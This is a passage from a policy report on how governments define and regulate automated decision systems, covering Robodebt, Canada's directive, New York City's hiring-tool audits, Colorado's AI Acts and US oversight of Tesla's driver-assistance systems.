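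Human review would have helped too, but only if the reviewer had more information than the program. An official who saw only the packing worker's tax total and the averaged figure would have confirmed that the division was correct. The Attorney-General's Department gives a similar example of empty review, in which a person signs a computer's recommended decision without analysing the data. According to FOX 17 (2016), Michigan's agency said employees would start double-checking MiDAS's findings in autumn 2015, two years after the launch.

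People also need to know what they are accused of and the deadline for objecting. Michigan's auditor found that in 2014 the agency had failed to give proper notice to people accused through MiDAS, which stopped them from appealing in time. Australians did appeal, and tribunals repeatedly rejected income averaging, but the scheme stayed in place until 2019, as Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes. Those rulings would have protected more people if a loss had obliged the department to suspend the method for everyone.

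It is less certain that internal safeguards would have stopped Robodebt. The inquiry heard evidence that officials ignored serious questions and advice about whether the scheme was legal, so they might have ignored bad test results too. This is a good reason to make agencies publish their tests or let an outside body audit them.

### Canada's directive on automated decisions

Canada's federal government has had rules of this kind since 2019. The 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* defines an automated decision system as "any technology that either assists or replaces the judgment of human decision-makers". It names rules-based systems and regression alongside neural networks. The directive applies when a department uses such a system for an administrative decision, one that affects someone's legal rights, privileges or interests.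 It covers a system even if an officer makes the final decision, which avoids arguments over how much the software influenced the officer.

Before launch, the department must publish an impact assessment and test the data and the model for bias. It must also consult its lawyers from the concept stage and offer people a way to challenge decisions. Other duties, such as notice and outside expert review, depend on the impact level.

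A department finds that level by answering 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about mitigation, worth up to 75. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* converts the result into a percentage, which determines one of four levels. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that a human must make the final decision at the top two levels.

Suppose a benefits program gets 96 risk points, or 57% of the maximum. That puts it at Level III, where it may not decide alone. If the department scores at least 80% on mitigation, however, the tool takes 15% off the risk score. That leaves 81.6 points, or 48%, and moves the program to Level II, where the 2023 text allows it to decide without direct human involvement. The department answers the questionnaire itself, and the instructions tell it to choose the lowest-scoring option when it does not know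 an answer, so not knowing about a risk can lower a program's level.

The directive is in force in 2026. The latest amendments gave departments until 24 June 2026 to make older systems comply, according to Etemad (2026) in *SCITUS*. But the directive is an internal government instrument that binds about 97 federal institutions and no private companies. It does not bind the Canada Revenue Agency, so it would not cover a Robodebt run by the tax agency, whatever technique the system used. A broader AI bill died in January 2025, and the government confirmed in June 2026 that it would not introduce a successor, Etemad reports.

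### Keeping calculators out

A law that applies regardless of technique can cover almost anything with a processor. The Canadian directive covers "any system, tool, or statistical model" used for a decision, which, read literally, includes an officer's pocket calculator. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* narrows this to software that replaces or assists judgment. Programs that only automate calculations or apply clear legal criteria, such as a minimum age of 18, are out of scope, as are spam filters and programs that check whether a form is complete. A spreadsheet that totals fees from a published price list is therefore exempt, but one that ranks applicants by points that officials devised is not.

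Robodebt is a hard test for this exemption because officials could have called income averaging a mere calculation. However, no law required them to assume that people earned the same amount every fortnight. They used that assumption in place of evidence, and the guide covers rules that people developed through their own judgment. The exemption works correctly here only if someone checks where the formula came from, and the department that wants to run the program makes that check first.

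Programs that exercise no judgment can still go wrong. Suppose a program applies a minimum age of 18 but reads the birth date 11/03/2008 as 3 November instead of 11 March. It will turn the applicant away for nearly eight months after her eighteenth birthday and make similar mistakes with thousands of other people. This program appears to be exempt under the Canadian guide. Testing it on a few sample birth dates would take little work, so drafters could exempt simple calculators from every duty except this testing.

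Technique does matter for some risks. The Attorney-General's Department warns that a learning system may inherit bias from past decisions, and that even its programmers may be unable to explain a particular result. Canada accounts for this in its questionnaire, where questions about the algorithm carry at most 15 of the 169 risk points, compared with 52 for questions about impact. Using an opaque model can therefore lead to stricter duties, but some duties apply even when the model is transparent.

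Rules about decisions also leave out much of what governments do with AI. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) found that departments used 86% of the 409 systems on Canada's federal AI register internally for efficiency. Many of these probably make no decision about anyone's rights, so other rules would have to cover risks such as leaked data.

### Australia's unfinished reform

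Even before Robodebt, Australian law did not distinguish between automated systems by technique. Since 2001, social security legislation has allowed the head of the department to arrange for "computer programs" to make decisions. The Attorney-General's Department found 46 cases of primary legislation that authorise automated decisions. Some include safeguards, but others only grant the power.

The Royal Commission recommended that the government consider creating one consistent framework for automated decisions and a body to audit them. The framework would include a clear path to review, plain-language explanations, and business rules and algorithms open to independent experts. The government agreed to consider both recommendations and held a consultation from November 2024 to January 2025.

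The consultation paper covers both handwritten rules and machine learning, and considers limiting the framework by the kind of government action involved. A framework that covered only final decisions could miss a program that picks people for investigation. Extending it to all "administrative actions" would cover that program, but the department warns that agencies would then bear costs for some actions that don't directly affect anyone's rights.

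In July 2026 the government named the framework as one of its AI safety priorities (Pollock, 2026, *Govt to develop framework regulating the use of ADM within federal agencies*). It was still consulting in September, when the independent MP Kate Chaney introduced a private member's bill. The bill would apply to "significant" automated action by federal bodies (OPAX, 2026, *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026*). It would require risk assessments, notice and explanations, and would generally forbid agencies to automate discretionary judgments. High-risk systems would need a human override, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman could audit agencies. According to an article on Chaney's website (2026), the government is unlikely to support the bill.

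Agencies have continued to automate decisions. *Robodebt encore?* (Weisenberger, 2026) reported that UTS warned in June that a disability bill would allow automated decisions with few safeguards, and that Parliament passed the bill in August. In a speech quoted in The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt*, Chaney told Parliament that an automated tool had determined older people's aged care support packages for most of a year, and that staff could not override results they believed were wrong. After complaints and a revolt in the Senate, the government introduced a fix, but Chaney said it applies only to results that are "clearly incorrect".

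## Hiring tools in New York City and high-risk systems in Colorado

Canada's directive applies even when an official makes the final decision, but New York City's and Colorado's laws for private employers impose duties only when a program has enough influence on a decision. Between them, the two jurisdictions have tried three definitions of "enough."

### What New York requires

New York City enacted Local Law 144 in 2021 and began enforcing it on 5 July 2023. It covers "automated employment decision tools", which employers use to screen job applicants or staff seeking promotion. An employer that uses such a tool must have an independent auditor audit it for bias every year and must post a summary of the results on its website. It must also notify applicants at least ten business days before using the tool.

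The auditor calculates the share of each sex and each racial or ethnic group that the tool selects, then divides each share by the highest one to get the impact ratio. In an example from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), a tool selects 667 of 1,390 men (48%) and 555 of 1,181 women (47%), so the ratio for women is 0.979. Under a rule of thumb in US federal discrimination law, a ratio below 0.8 justifies a closer look. The city's law sets no minimum, so it lets an employer keep using a tool with a ratio of 0.5 once the employer has published the figure.

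### How the city defined influence

The statutory definition, which appears in Inside Privacy's *NYC Artificial Intelligence Rule to Take Effect July 5, 2023*, covers tools that issue "simplified output", such as a score, and that employers use "to substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". Most people would probably agree that a score substantially assists a recruiter who looks at it before every decision. But under the department's final rule, a tool meets this test only if the employer does one of three things:

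- relies solely on the output, "with no other factors considered"
- gives the output more weight than any other criterion
- uses the output to overrule a conclusion based on other factors, such as a recruiter's judgment

Comparing weights this way produces odd results. The law covers a tool whose score counts for 34% alongside two other criteria at 33% each, but not one whose score counts for 45% alongside an interview at 55%. A vendor could also split its output into three scores for skills, experience and "culture fit". If each counted for 20% and an interview for 40%, the employer could argue that the law did not apply because no single score outweighed the interview, even though software determined 60% of the result.

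The narrow phrase "no other factors considered" was already in the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Proposed Rule Amendments* (2022), a draft from that December. The department later said it had changed the definition in that draft to ensure "greater focus". The final version widened the other half of the definition, which concerns technique. That half covers any mathematical method that makes predictions or classifications if a computer at least partly chooses the inputs and their weights. A logistic regression fitted to past hires would therefore qualify, but a points list that a manager wrote by hand would not.

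Employers cannot avoid the law merely by having a person make the final hiring decision. The department gives the example of a tool that screens résumés, which needs an audit even though people choose among the remaining applicants. To avoid the audit, the employer has to say that a person also weighs other factors during screening. For example, it could adopt a policy that recruiters give the score, the cover letter and past experience equal weight. The law does not require the employer to file that policy or even to tell the city that it has a tool.

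*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) points out that two employers can use identical models and have different legal duties. An audit may protect an applicant at one company but not at the other, depending on how each company describes its internal process.

### Counting audits from the outside

Wright and colleagues tried to measure compliance from an applicant's position. They randomly selected 391 employers from a list of 511, made up largely of companies that had recently hired Cornell University graduates. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell students with an hour's training searched the employers' websites and their LinkedIn and Indeed profiles, for up to 30 minutes per employer. The researchers checked what the students found, and the consumer group Consumer Reports emailed the employers to ask about anything the search had missed.

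| Employers | Number | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without open jobs there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

Only 11 of the 511 employers had posted both an audit and a notice. The list included companies that the researchers already knew had posted audits, so the 5% figure for audits may be too high even for employers of this kind. The figure for notices may be too low, because the city allows employers to send notices by email and the students did not submit applications.

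The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may have acted lawfully because they used no hiring tool, or used one in a way that the city's rule does not cover. Others may have used a covered tool without knowing about the law, or paid for an audit and kept it private, which would be violations. An outsider cannot distinguish these cases, because in each one the employer's website shows no audit. The researchers call this problem "null compliance." They can count the employers that comply but cannot tell how many were required to.

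The replies suggest that employers often excluded themselves from the law. Of the 26 that answered the emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One company said it used such tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York City. Another posted an audit but added a long disclaimer saying it believed the law did not cover its tool.

Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.8, but auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level. Some also said that clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. One employer in New York had taken down a report with two low ratios before the students began searching, although it may simply have stopped using the tool.

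Employers whose hiring tools have low impact ratios have the strongest reason to avoid being covered by Local Law 144. The law doesn't penalize a low ratio, but publishing one could prompt a federal investigation or a private lawsuit. The city's fine is at most $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 for one violation that lasts a year. Wright and colleagues note that a discrimination case can cost much more.

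### Complaints and the Comptroller's audit

The city has relied mainly on complaints to find violations, but a rejected applicant seldom knows that software scored her résumé or how much the score counted. By September 2024 the department had received no complaints about the law, according to Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024). In the same article, the journalist Hilke Schellmann said that companies could avoid the law by claiming "some human involvement" in hiring. That slightly overstates the loophole, because the law still covers a tool that outweighs every other criterion, even when people are involved. In practice, though, nobody outside the company can check how much weight it gives the tool.

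In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review that called the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective". The Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 hotline, and 75% of the calls never reached the department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. One company may account for several of these, so the finding does not mean that 17 of the 32 companies broke the law.

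All 32 companies had published audits. Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department found them through publications from Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union. The comparison therefore shows how carefully the city checked employers that had accepted that the law applied to them, and very little about those that had decided it did not. The Comptroller's staff also searched federal discrimination cases and consumer complaints for other possible users of hiring tools, which the department had not routinely done.

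The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another. It promised to handle complaints better, consult the city's technology office and ask employers for demonstrations of their tools. But it refused to look for violations that no one had complained about, or to find out why it received so few complaints. It cited limited resources and said there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance. The department was unlikely to have found such evidence, because it received so few complaints and did not search for violations in any other way.

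It is unclear whether the department could legally have done more. Wright and colleagues wrote that it had no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller concluded that it had this power and rarely used it.

The department replied before Sam Levine, a former head of consumer protection at the US Federal Trade Commission, became commissioner in early 2026. Since then it has gained money, staff and a research and analytics division, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), and it has made algorithmic decisions one of its priorities. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reports that Levine's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws. Better enforcement would help applicants whose employers use a tool the rule covers. But the three-part test appears unchanged, so an investigator who finds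 an influential tool would still have to show that the employer gave it more weight than any other factor.

### Colorado's 2024 Act

Colorado's 2024 Artificial Intelligence Act, Senate Bill 24-205, set a much lower threshold. It applied to any "high-risk artificial intelligence system", meaning one that made a "consequential decision" or was a "substantial factor" in making one. A decision was consequential if it significantly affected a person's access to jobs, education, loans, housing, insurance, health care, legal services or essential government services, or their cost to that person.

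Under the Act, a "substantial factor" could carry little weight in a decision. An AI system's output qualified if it assisted in making the decision and was capable of altering the outcome. Suppose a résumé score counts for up to 5 points out of 100, and two people compete for the last interview. The first has 71 points from the other criteria and the second has 70. The tool gives the first person 2 points and the second 4, so the second wins by 74 to 73. The résumé score would have qualified as a substantial factor because it changed the result, even though its weight was only 5%.

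The Act's high-risk category excluded ordinary software, including calculators, databases, spreadsheets, spell-checkers and spam filters, unless the software made a consequential decision or was a substantial factor in one. Software that did neither was already outside the category, so the list reassured companies but exempted little. A separate exclusion for systems intended to perform a narrow procedural task had more practical effect.

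Developers and deployers would have had to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. Most deployers would also have had to run a risk-management program and assess each system's impact every year.

The Colorado Act never took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed it in 2024 but called for revisions, and lawmakers later delayed its start from February to 30 June 2026. In December 2025, President Donald Trump issued an executive order that criticised the Act as "excessive State regulation", according to Holland & Knight (2026). The AI developer xAI sued in April 2026, and the US Department of Justice intervened on its side. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April. Polis signed a replacement law on 14 May.

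### Old and new definitions compared

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) drops the term "high-risk" and regulates "automated decision-making technology" instead. It applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) warned in May that xAI's lawsuit could delay it.

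| Clause | 2024 Act (never applied) | 2026 Act (from January 2027) |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | A machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs | Any technology that processes personal data and computes an output used in a decision about an individual |
| Influence | The output assists the decision and could alter the outcome | The output is more than a minimal factor and affects the outcome |
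| Ordinary software | Exempt unless it is a substantial factor | Exempt outright, but a spreadsheet only if it needs human analysis and uses no machine learning |
| Summaries | No general exemption if someone bases a decision on them | Exempt if the tool only summarises, organises or presents information for human review |
| General chatbots | Exempt with a policy against discriminatory or harmful content, unless they are a substantial factor | Exempt if nobody markets, configures or intends them for such decisions and the usage policy forbids it |
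| Areas of life | Eight, including legal services | The same, without legal services |

The new Act imposes lighter duties than the 2024 Act, and several law firms describe it as narrower, but it defines the technology more broadly. The 2024 definition, like the EU's, used the word "infers", which arguably excludes handwritten rules. The new definition requires only computation, so it would cover a program that ranks applicants by points that a manager made up.

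However, the exemption for ordinary software now has a practical effect. An employer could reject every applicant without a degree by querying its applicant records, then argue that it had used only a database. The Act separately excludes narrow data-processing tasks only if they do not materially influence a decision, but the exemption for databases has no such condition. Courts may well read "databases" more narrowly, but until they do, companies with simple screening software have an argument they would not have had under the 2024 Act.

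The test of influence now depends on what an output actually does, rather than what it could do. In the example with the 5-point score, the tool determined who got the last interview but made no difference to an applicant who was 30 points behind. On a strict reading, the new Act might therefore cover the same tool for one applicant and not for another. This is awkward because the employer must give notice before using the tool, when it can't yet know whose result the score will affect. It is sensible for the employer to notify everyone, which takes little effort because a prominent public notice is enough.

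The Act also gives ranking, scoring and recommending as examples of how an output affects an outcome, so it should be hard to claim that a ranking had no influence. Colorado's attorney general may issue rules clarifying the test, including presumptions about when it is met.

### Who gained and lost duties

The broadest duty that Colorado's 2024 Act placed on employers and other deployers was an affirmative duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) notes that the replacement removes it. Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law* describes a change from a broad governance framework to notice, record-keeping and human review. Existing discrimination law still applies, so an employer remains liable for unlawful results but does not have to look for them in advance.

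Vendors in Colorado still have to tell their customers what a tool is for, what kinds of data they trained it on, and where it should not be used. These duties cover only the uses the vendor sold, marketed or configured the tool for. New York puts no such duties on vendors, although most employers there lease their tools and cannot inspect the model or its training data. Colorado also voids contract terms that require one company to pay for the other's discrimination, which makes it harder for a vendor to pass its liability on to the employer.

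Some companies that use simple, hand-written scoring programs have duties under the new Act but probably had none under the 2024 Act. Many health-care companies are exempt from most of the new Act, except when hiring. Insurers that comply with a separate Colorado law on algorithms are treated as complying with the new Act in their insurance business, but not in their hiring.

A rejected applicant is entitled to a plain-language account of the decision and the tool's role in it within 30 days. She can also correct wrong personal data and ask for a human review "to the extent commercially reasonable". The Act defines that review unusually well, requiring the reviewer to have the authority to change the decision, consider the relevant primary evidence available, and not default to the software's output. An official who only checked Robodebt's arithmetic would not have met this standard.

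Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, and companies usually get 60 days to fix a violation first. Lawmakers set aside $46,190 for the work in the first budget year, assuming it would take 0.4 of a full-time employee.

### One résumé-ranking tool under three definitions

Suppose a retail chain receives 1,000 applications for 20 trainee posts. A vendor's program, trained on records of past hires, gives each résumé a score from 0 to 100. The chain could use these scores in several ways.

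| How the chain uses the tool | New York City | Colorado, 2024 Act | Colorado, 2026 Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiters see only the 100 highest scores | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Score 40%, written test 30%, experience 30% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Score 30%, written test 35%, experience 35% | No | Yes | Very probably |
| Recruiters see the ranking and weigh "everything", without fixed weights | Depends on the chain's account | Yes | Very probably |
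| The tool writes summaries but gives no scores | Probably not | Yes | Probably not |

Lowering the score's weight from 40% to 30% takes the chain outside New York's law, but it may barely change who gets an interview. Suppose the tool's scores run from 10 to 95, while recruiters give almost everyone between 70 and 75 for the test and for experience. At a weight of 30%, the tool's scores can separate two applicants by 0.3 × 85 = 25.5 points. The other two criteria together can separate them by only 0.7 × 5 = 3.5 points, so the tool's score would still determine nearly every place on the shortlist, even though it has the smallest weight.

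A regulator could measure this influence by taking last year's applications, giving everyone the same tool score, and counting how many of the 100 people on the shortlist would be replaced. If 80 would be, the tool has a large influence, whatever weight the hiring policy gives its score. This test needs records of the scores and the other ratings. It works less well when recruiters use no fixed weights, because their own ratings may already reflect a tool ranking they have seen.

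Suppose that 600 men and 400 women applied, and that the shortlist has 72 men and 28 women. The selection rates are 12% and 7%, so the impact ratio for women is 0.58. New York City requires an audit for this kind of gap if the score counts for 40%, but not if it counts for 30%. Colorado's 2024 Act would have required the chain to assess the risk of discrimination at either weight. Under the 2026 Act, each of the 372 women who did not make the shortlist can request an individual review, but the chain does not have to compare women with men. A reviewer who looks at one woman's file may find nothing wrong, because the gap is visible only across all the applications.

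New York City therefore requires the more useful check but makes it easy to avoid. Colorado's test of influence is hard to avoid, but it triggers weaker duties.

The last row of the table matters more now that recruiters can ask a language model to summarise every résumé. A summary that omits a career-changer's relevant experience can keep her from getting an interview, just as a low score can. The 2024 Act covered any AI-generated content that someone used as a basis for the decision. Its replacement exempts tools that only summarise, without recommending or ranking.

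### How narrow the wording should be

Employers have good reasons to want a threshold. Recruiters use software to schedule interviews, transcribe calls and search for keywords, and an annual independent audit of every program that helps with hiring would be expensive and mostly pointless. Employers also need to know in advance whether a law applies to them, and they can look up how much weight they give to a score.

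Publishing an audit is also a risk for companies, since federal law does not protect them if the results are unfavourable. Small groups can also make the figures misleading. In one of the New York department's own examples, three of four Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men score above the median, which gives an impact ratio of 1.00. If one of those three had scored below the median, the ratio would have been 0.67.

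Human recruiters can be biased too, and no law makes employers publish audits of them. If a law makes hiring software too difficult to use, employers may return to methods that nobody tests, and applicants will not necessarily be better off. In Colorado, companies worried about the cost of the 2024 Act, and Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* reports that some in the technology industry feared firms would avoid doing business in the state. CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026) reports that Robert Rodriguez, the Senate majority leader and a sponsor of the 2026 Act, called the earlier law "pretty aggressive".

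Worker and civil-rights advocates object to narrow wording first because applicants can find out so little. Consumer Reports' *New Research* concludes that New York's law falls far short of its goals because job seekers cannot realistically find or use the documents that employers must publish. Narrow wording makes this worse, since an applicant who finds no audit cannot tell whether she has grounds for a complaint. Most applicants are also rejected at the screening stage, where employers rely most on software and a recruiter may spend only seconds on each résumé. A rule that exempts a tool because a recruiter also looked briefly at the cover letter particularly fails the applicants rejected at this stage.

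The employers' arguments justify exempting software that makes no judgment about a person, such as a calendar or a transcription program, but not letting employers decide whether they need an audit by stating how much weight they give a tool's output, especially when those with the worst results gain most from avoiding one. The European Commission does not treat human involvement as exempting a system from high-risk status under the EU AI Act. The risk of publishing audit results is a stronger objection, but a city could address it by letting employers send small-sample or unfavourable results to the regulator first, with time to fix the tool, while still requiring the audit.

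## Driver assistance and automated driving in the United States

New York employers can avoid a bias audit by saying that recruiters weigh things besides a program's score. Carmakers have a similar choice in California, where a car that steers, accelerates and brakes by itself needs no special permit if its manufacturer requires a human to watch the road the whole time.

### The line between Level 2 and Level 3

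SAE International, a US-based association of engineers, sorts driving automation into six levels. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) and the federal car-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), both accept SAE's definitions.

| Level | What the car does | What the human does | California permit |
|---|---|---|---|
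| 0 | At most warns or brakes briefly | Drives | No |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Does the rest of the driving | No |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road at all times and corrects the car | No |
| 3 | Does all the driving in certain conditions | May look away, but takes over when the car asks | Yes |
| 4 | Does all the driving in certain conditions, and stops safely by itself | Nothing, in those conditions | Yes |
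| 5 | Does all the driving everywhere | Nothing | Yes |

A Level 2 car and a Level 3 car may do the same things on the same road, but they differ in who has to notice a truck stopped in the lane. At Level 2 that is the driver's job, even if the car usually brakes for trucks.

California's Vehicle Code exempts driver assistance that cannot drive a car "without the active control or monitoring of a human operator". This exemption covers Level 2 systems, so the following requirements do not apply to them. For a system that can drive without that supervision, a manufacturer needs one DMV permit to test cars on public roads and another to offer them to the public. Companies that test have had to carry $5 million in insurance or an equivalent, train their test drivers and report collisions within ten days. For a deployment permit, the manufacturer must also state where the system is designed to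 work and certify that it cannot operate anywhere else.

Federal law has no such permit at any level. Manufacturers certify for themselves that their cars meet federal standards, and NHTSA can seek a recall if a car turns out to have a safety defect.

### Who decides the level

A feature's SAE level depends on what the manufacturer designed it to do, including the human's role, rather than on a test. The manufacturer's description therefore matters a great deal, as a provider's stated "intended purpose" does under the EU AI Act.

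Suppose a system drives on freeways for an average of 5,000 miles between serious mistakes. If the manufacturer tells drivers to watch the road, the system is Level 2 and can be sold in California without a permit, but if it tells them they may read a book, the system is Level 3 and needs one. The software makes the same mistakes either way, so the case for treating the Level 3 version as more dangerous depends on whether Level 2 drivers actually watch the road.

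Tesla's two systems are both Level 2. Autopilot combines cruise control that adjusts to the car ahead with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. Full Self-Driving also follows a route, changes lanes and turns at intersections. Tesla requires drivers to supervise both systems. Mercedes-Benz needed a deployment permit in 2023 for a system that drove only on certain California highways, in daylight, at up to 40 miles per hour, because its drivers could look away and the car had to drive without their supervision. But customers using Full Self-Driving encounter cyclists and cross traffic, which the Mercedes system never had to handle.

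The DMV does not always accept a company's claim that its cars are not autonomous. In December 2016 Uber began carrying passengers in self-driving prototypes in San Francisco without a permit, arguing that the cars were not autonomous because an employee had to monitor them. The DMV revoked the registrations of 16 cars about a week later, and Uber eventually applied for a permit. Uber's argument was weak because it was openly developing a car that would need no driver. The same argument is much stronger for a manufacturer that sells a finished feature with instructions to supervise it.

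### What NHTSA found about attention

NHTSA began investigating Autopilot in 2021, after Teslas crashed at scenes where emergency crews were working. In its closing summary, *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), the agency wrote that Autopilot is "characterized by Tesla" as Level 2. NHTSA could investigate regardless of that classification, because the law on defects applies at every level of automation.

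Investigators reviewed 956 crashes reported up to August 2023. They set aside 489, mostly because the data were insufficient, another driver was at fault or Autopilot was off. The 489 also include 75 crashes with a test version of Full Self-Driving. The remaining 467 fell into three groups:

- 211 in which the front of the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver had time to react to
- 145 in which the car left a slippery road
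- 111 in which the driver had apparently switched off Autosteer by accident, by moving the wheel, and the car left the road

The first group, the frontal crashes, included 13 fatal crashes that killed 14 people. Investigators could determine how long the hazard had been visible in 109 of the group's crashes. It was visible for at least five seconds in 59 of them, and for at least ten seconds in 19 of those 59, according to NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024). A car at 70 miles per hour covers more than 500 feet in five seconds. In 82% of the 135 incidents where NHTSA could identify the driver's response, the driver braked less than a second before impact or not at all.

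These drivers had satisfied Tesla's attention checks. For years the car estimated attention from the slight turning force of a driver's hands on the steering wheel, as Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* explains, and some owners passed the check by wedging an orange or a water bottle into the wheel. Turning force is a proxy for having hands on the wheel, which is itself a proxy for attention, so a driver can pass without cheating while looking at a phone.

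NHTSA also compared Autopilot with other manufacturers' Level 2 systems and called Tesla an "industry outlier". When a driver steered slightly, the other systems it tested paused lane-centring and then resumed it. Autopilot resisted the driver's steering, and Autosteer switched off if the driver persisted. The agency thought this could discourage people from taking part in the driving. Sharing control is also dangerous when a driver switches Autosteer off by accident. In the 55 crashes of this kind that investigators studied in detail, cruise control stayed on while nobody steered, and 43 of the cars crashed within five seconds.

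Tesla filed a recall on 12 December 2023 for all 2,031,220 US cars with Autopilot, accepting that Autopilot's controls might not be sufficient to prevent misuse. The remedy was a software update with more effective warnings. By January 2026, the update had reached 98.8% of the cars, according to figures in NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026).

It is less clear that the update worked. NHTSA closed its investigation on 25 April 2024 and opened a new one into the update the same day. PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024) reported at least 20 crashes in cars that had received the update. When the agency's testers covered the cabin camera, they found no difference in when the warnings began before and after the update. NHTSA does not appear to have announced a conclusion.

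Full Self-Driving is under separate investigation. In October 2025 NHTSA opened a review of 2.88 million cars after 58 reports of traffic violations, such as running red lights. The reports included 14 crashes and 23 injuries, according to Xinhua's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2025). An earlier inquiry concerned crashes in poor visibility. Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the agency moved one of its Full Self-Driving investigations to an "engineering analysis", the stage that typically precedes a recall.

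### Crash reports that are not crash rates

Much of the evidence about Autopilot came from a reporting duty that applied on both sides of the line between Level 2 and Level 3. According to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2023), NHTSA's sources of timely crash reports were limited and inconsistent before June 2021. That month the agency issued Standing General Order 2021-01, which required manufacturers to report certain crashes if a system at Level 2 or above had been in use within the 30 seconds before impact.

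Of the 956 crashes in the Autopilot investigation, Tesla reported 510 under this order, all from a period of about a year. If NHTSA had limited the order to Level 3 and above, as California limits its permits, Tesla would not have had to report any of those 510.

The reports are good evidence that a certain kind of crash happens, but they cannot show whose system is safest. Calculating a crash rate requires the number of miles driven with the system on, which NHTSA does not collect under the order. Manufacturers also differ in how they learn of crashes. Tesla receives data automatically from cars that have a mobile signal and a working antenna, while most of the other manufacturers that NHTSA asked rely mainly on customer reports.

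Suppose two manufacturers' systems each have 100 crashes. The first company's cars drive 50 million miles with the system on, and the company learns of 90 crashes from data the cars send automatically. The second company's cars drive 25 million miles with the system on, and the company learns of 15 crashes from customers. The federal figures would show six times as many crashes for the first company, although its true crash rate is half the second's (two per million miles against four).

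Tesla's own safety figures have a different gap. They typically give the miles driven per crash in which an airbag or similar device fired. NHTSA found that airbags deploy in only 18% of crashes reported to the police, and that Tesla had not automatically received data on every Autopilot crash, or even every severe one. The agency therefore looked at how individual crashes happened and whether a driver could have avoided them, rather than relying on a simple comparison of counts.

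NHTSA has amended the order three times. The first amendment, in 2021, mainly changed the reporting form, and the second, in May 2023, made some changes the industry wanted. The third took effect on 16 June 2025 and "significantly eases" some duties, according to the law firm Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*. Companies now have five days instead of one to report the most serious crashes. They no longer have to report a Level 2 crash merely because a tow truck removed a vehicle, so a fall in Level 2 reports after June 2025 doesn't necessarily mean fewer crashes.

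According to Mondaq, the order was once due to expire in April 2026, and NHTSA said it would propose a rule to make it permanent. In a May 2026 filing, the U.S. Department of Transportation still treated the third amendment as the current version.

### California's case about the names

The DMV accused Tesla of false advertising in November 2023. Tesla's website had used the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" and described a system designed for trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat". According to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla's response to the DMV's false-advertising allegations* (2023), Tesla replied that the DMV had known about both names for years without objecting, and that the case violated its right to free speech.

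After a five-day hearing in July 2025, an administrative law judge sided with the DMV and proposed suspending Tesla's licences to manufacture and sell cars in California for 30 days. In December the DMV adopted the judge's findings but softened the penalty (California DMV, *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*, 2025). It permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension and gave Tesla 60 days to deal with the name "Autopilot" before the sales suspension would begin.

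Tesla had already changed the other name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". By 17 February 2026 it had also stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing, so neither suspension took effect, according to the California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026). Konnath (2026) reports in *Tesla Says Calif. DMV 'Baselessly' Called It A False Advertiser* that Tesla asked a Los Angeles court that month to vacate the ruling, which it said "wrongfully and baselessly" labels it a false advertiser. The finding stands unless the court sets it aside.

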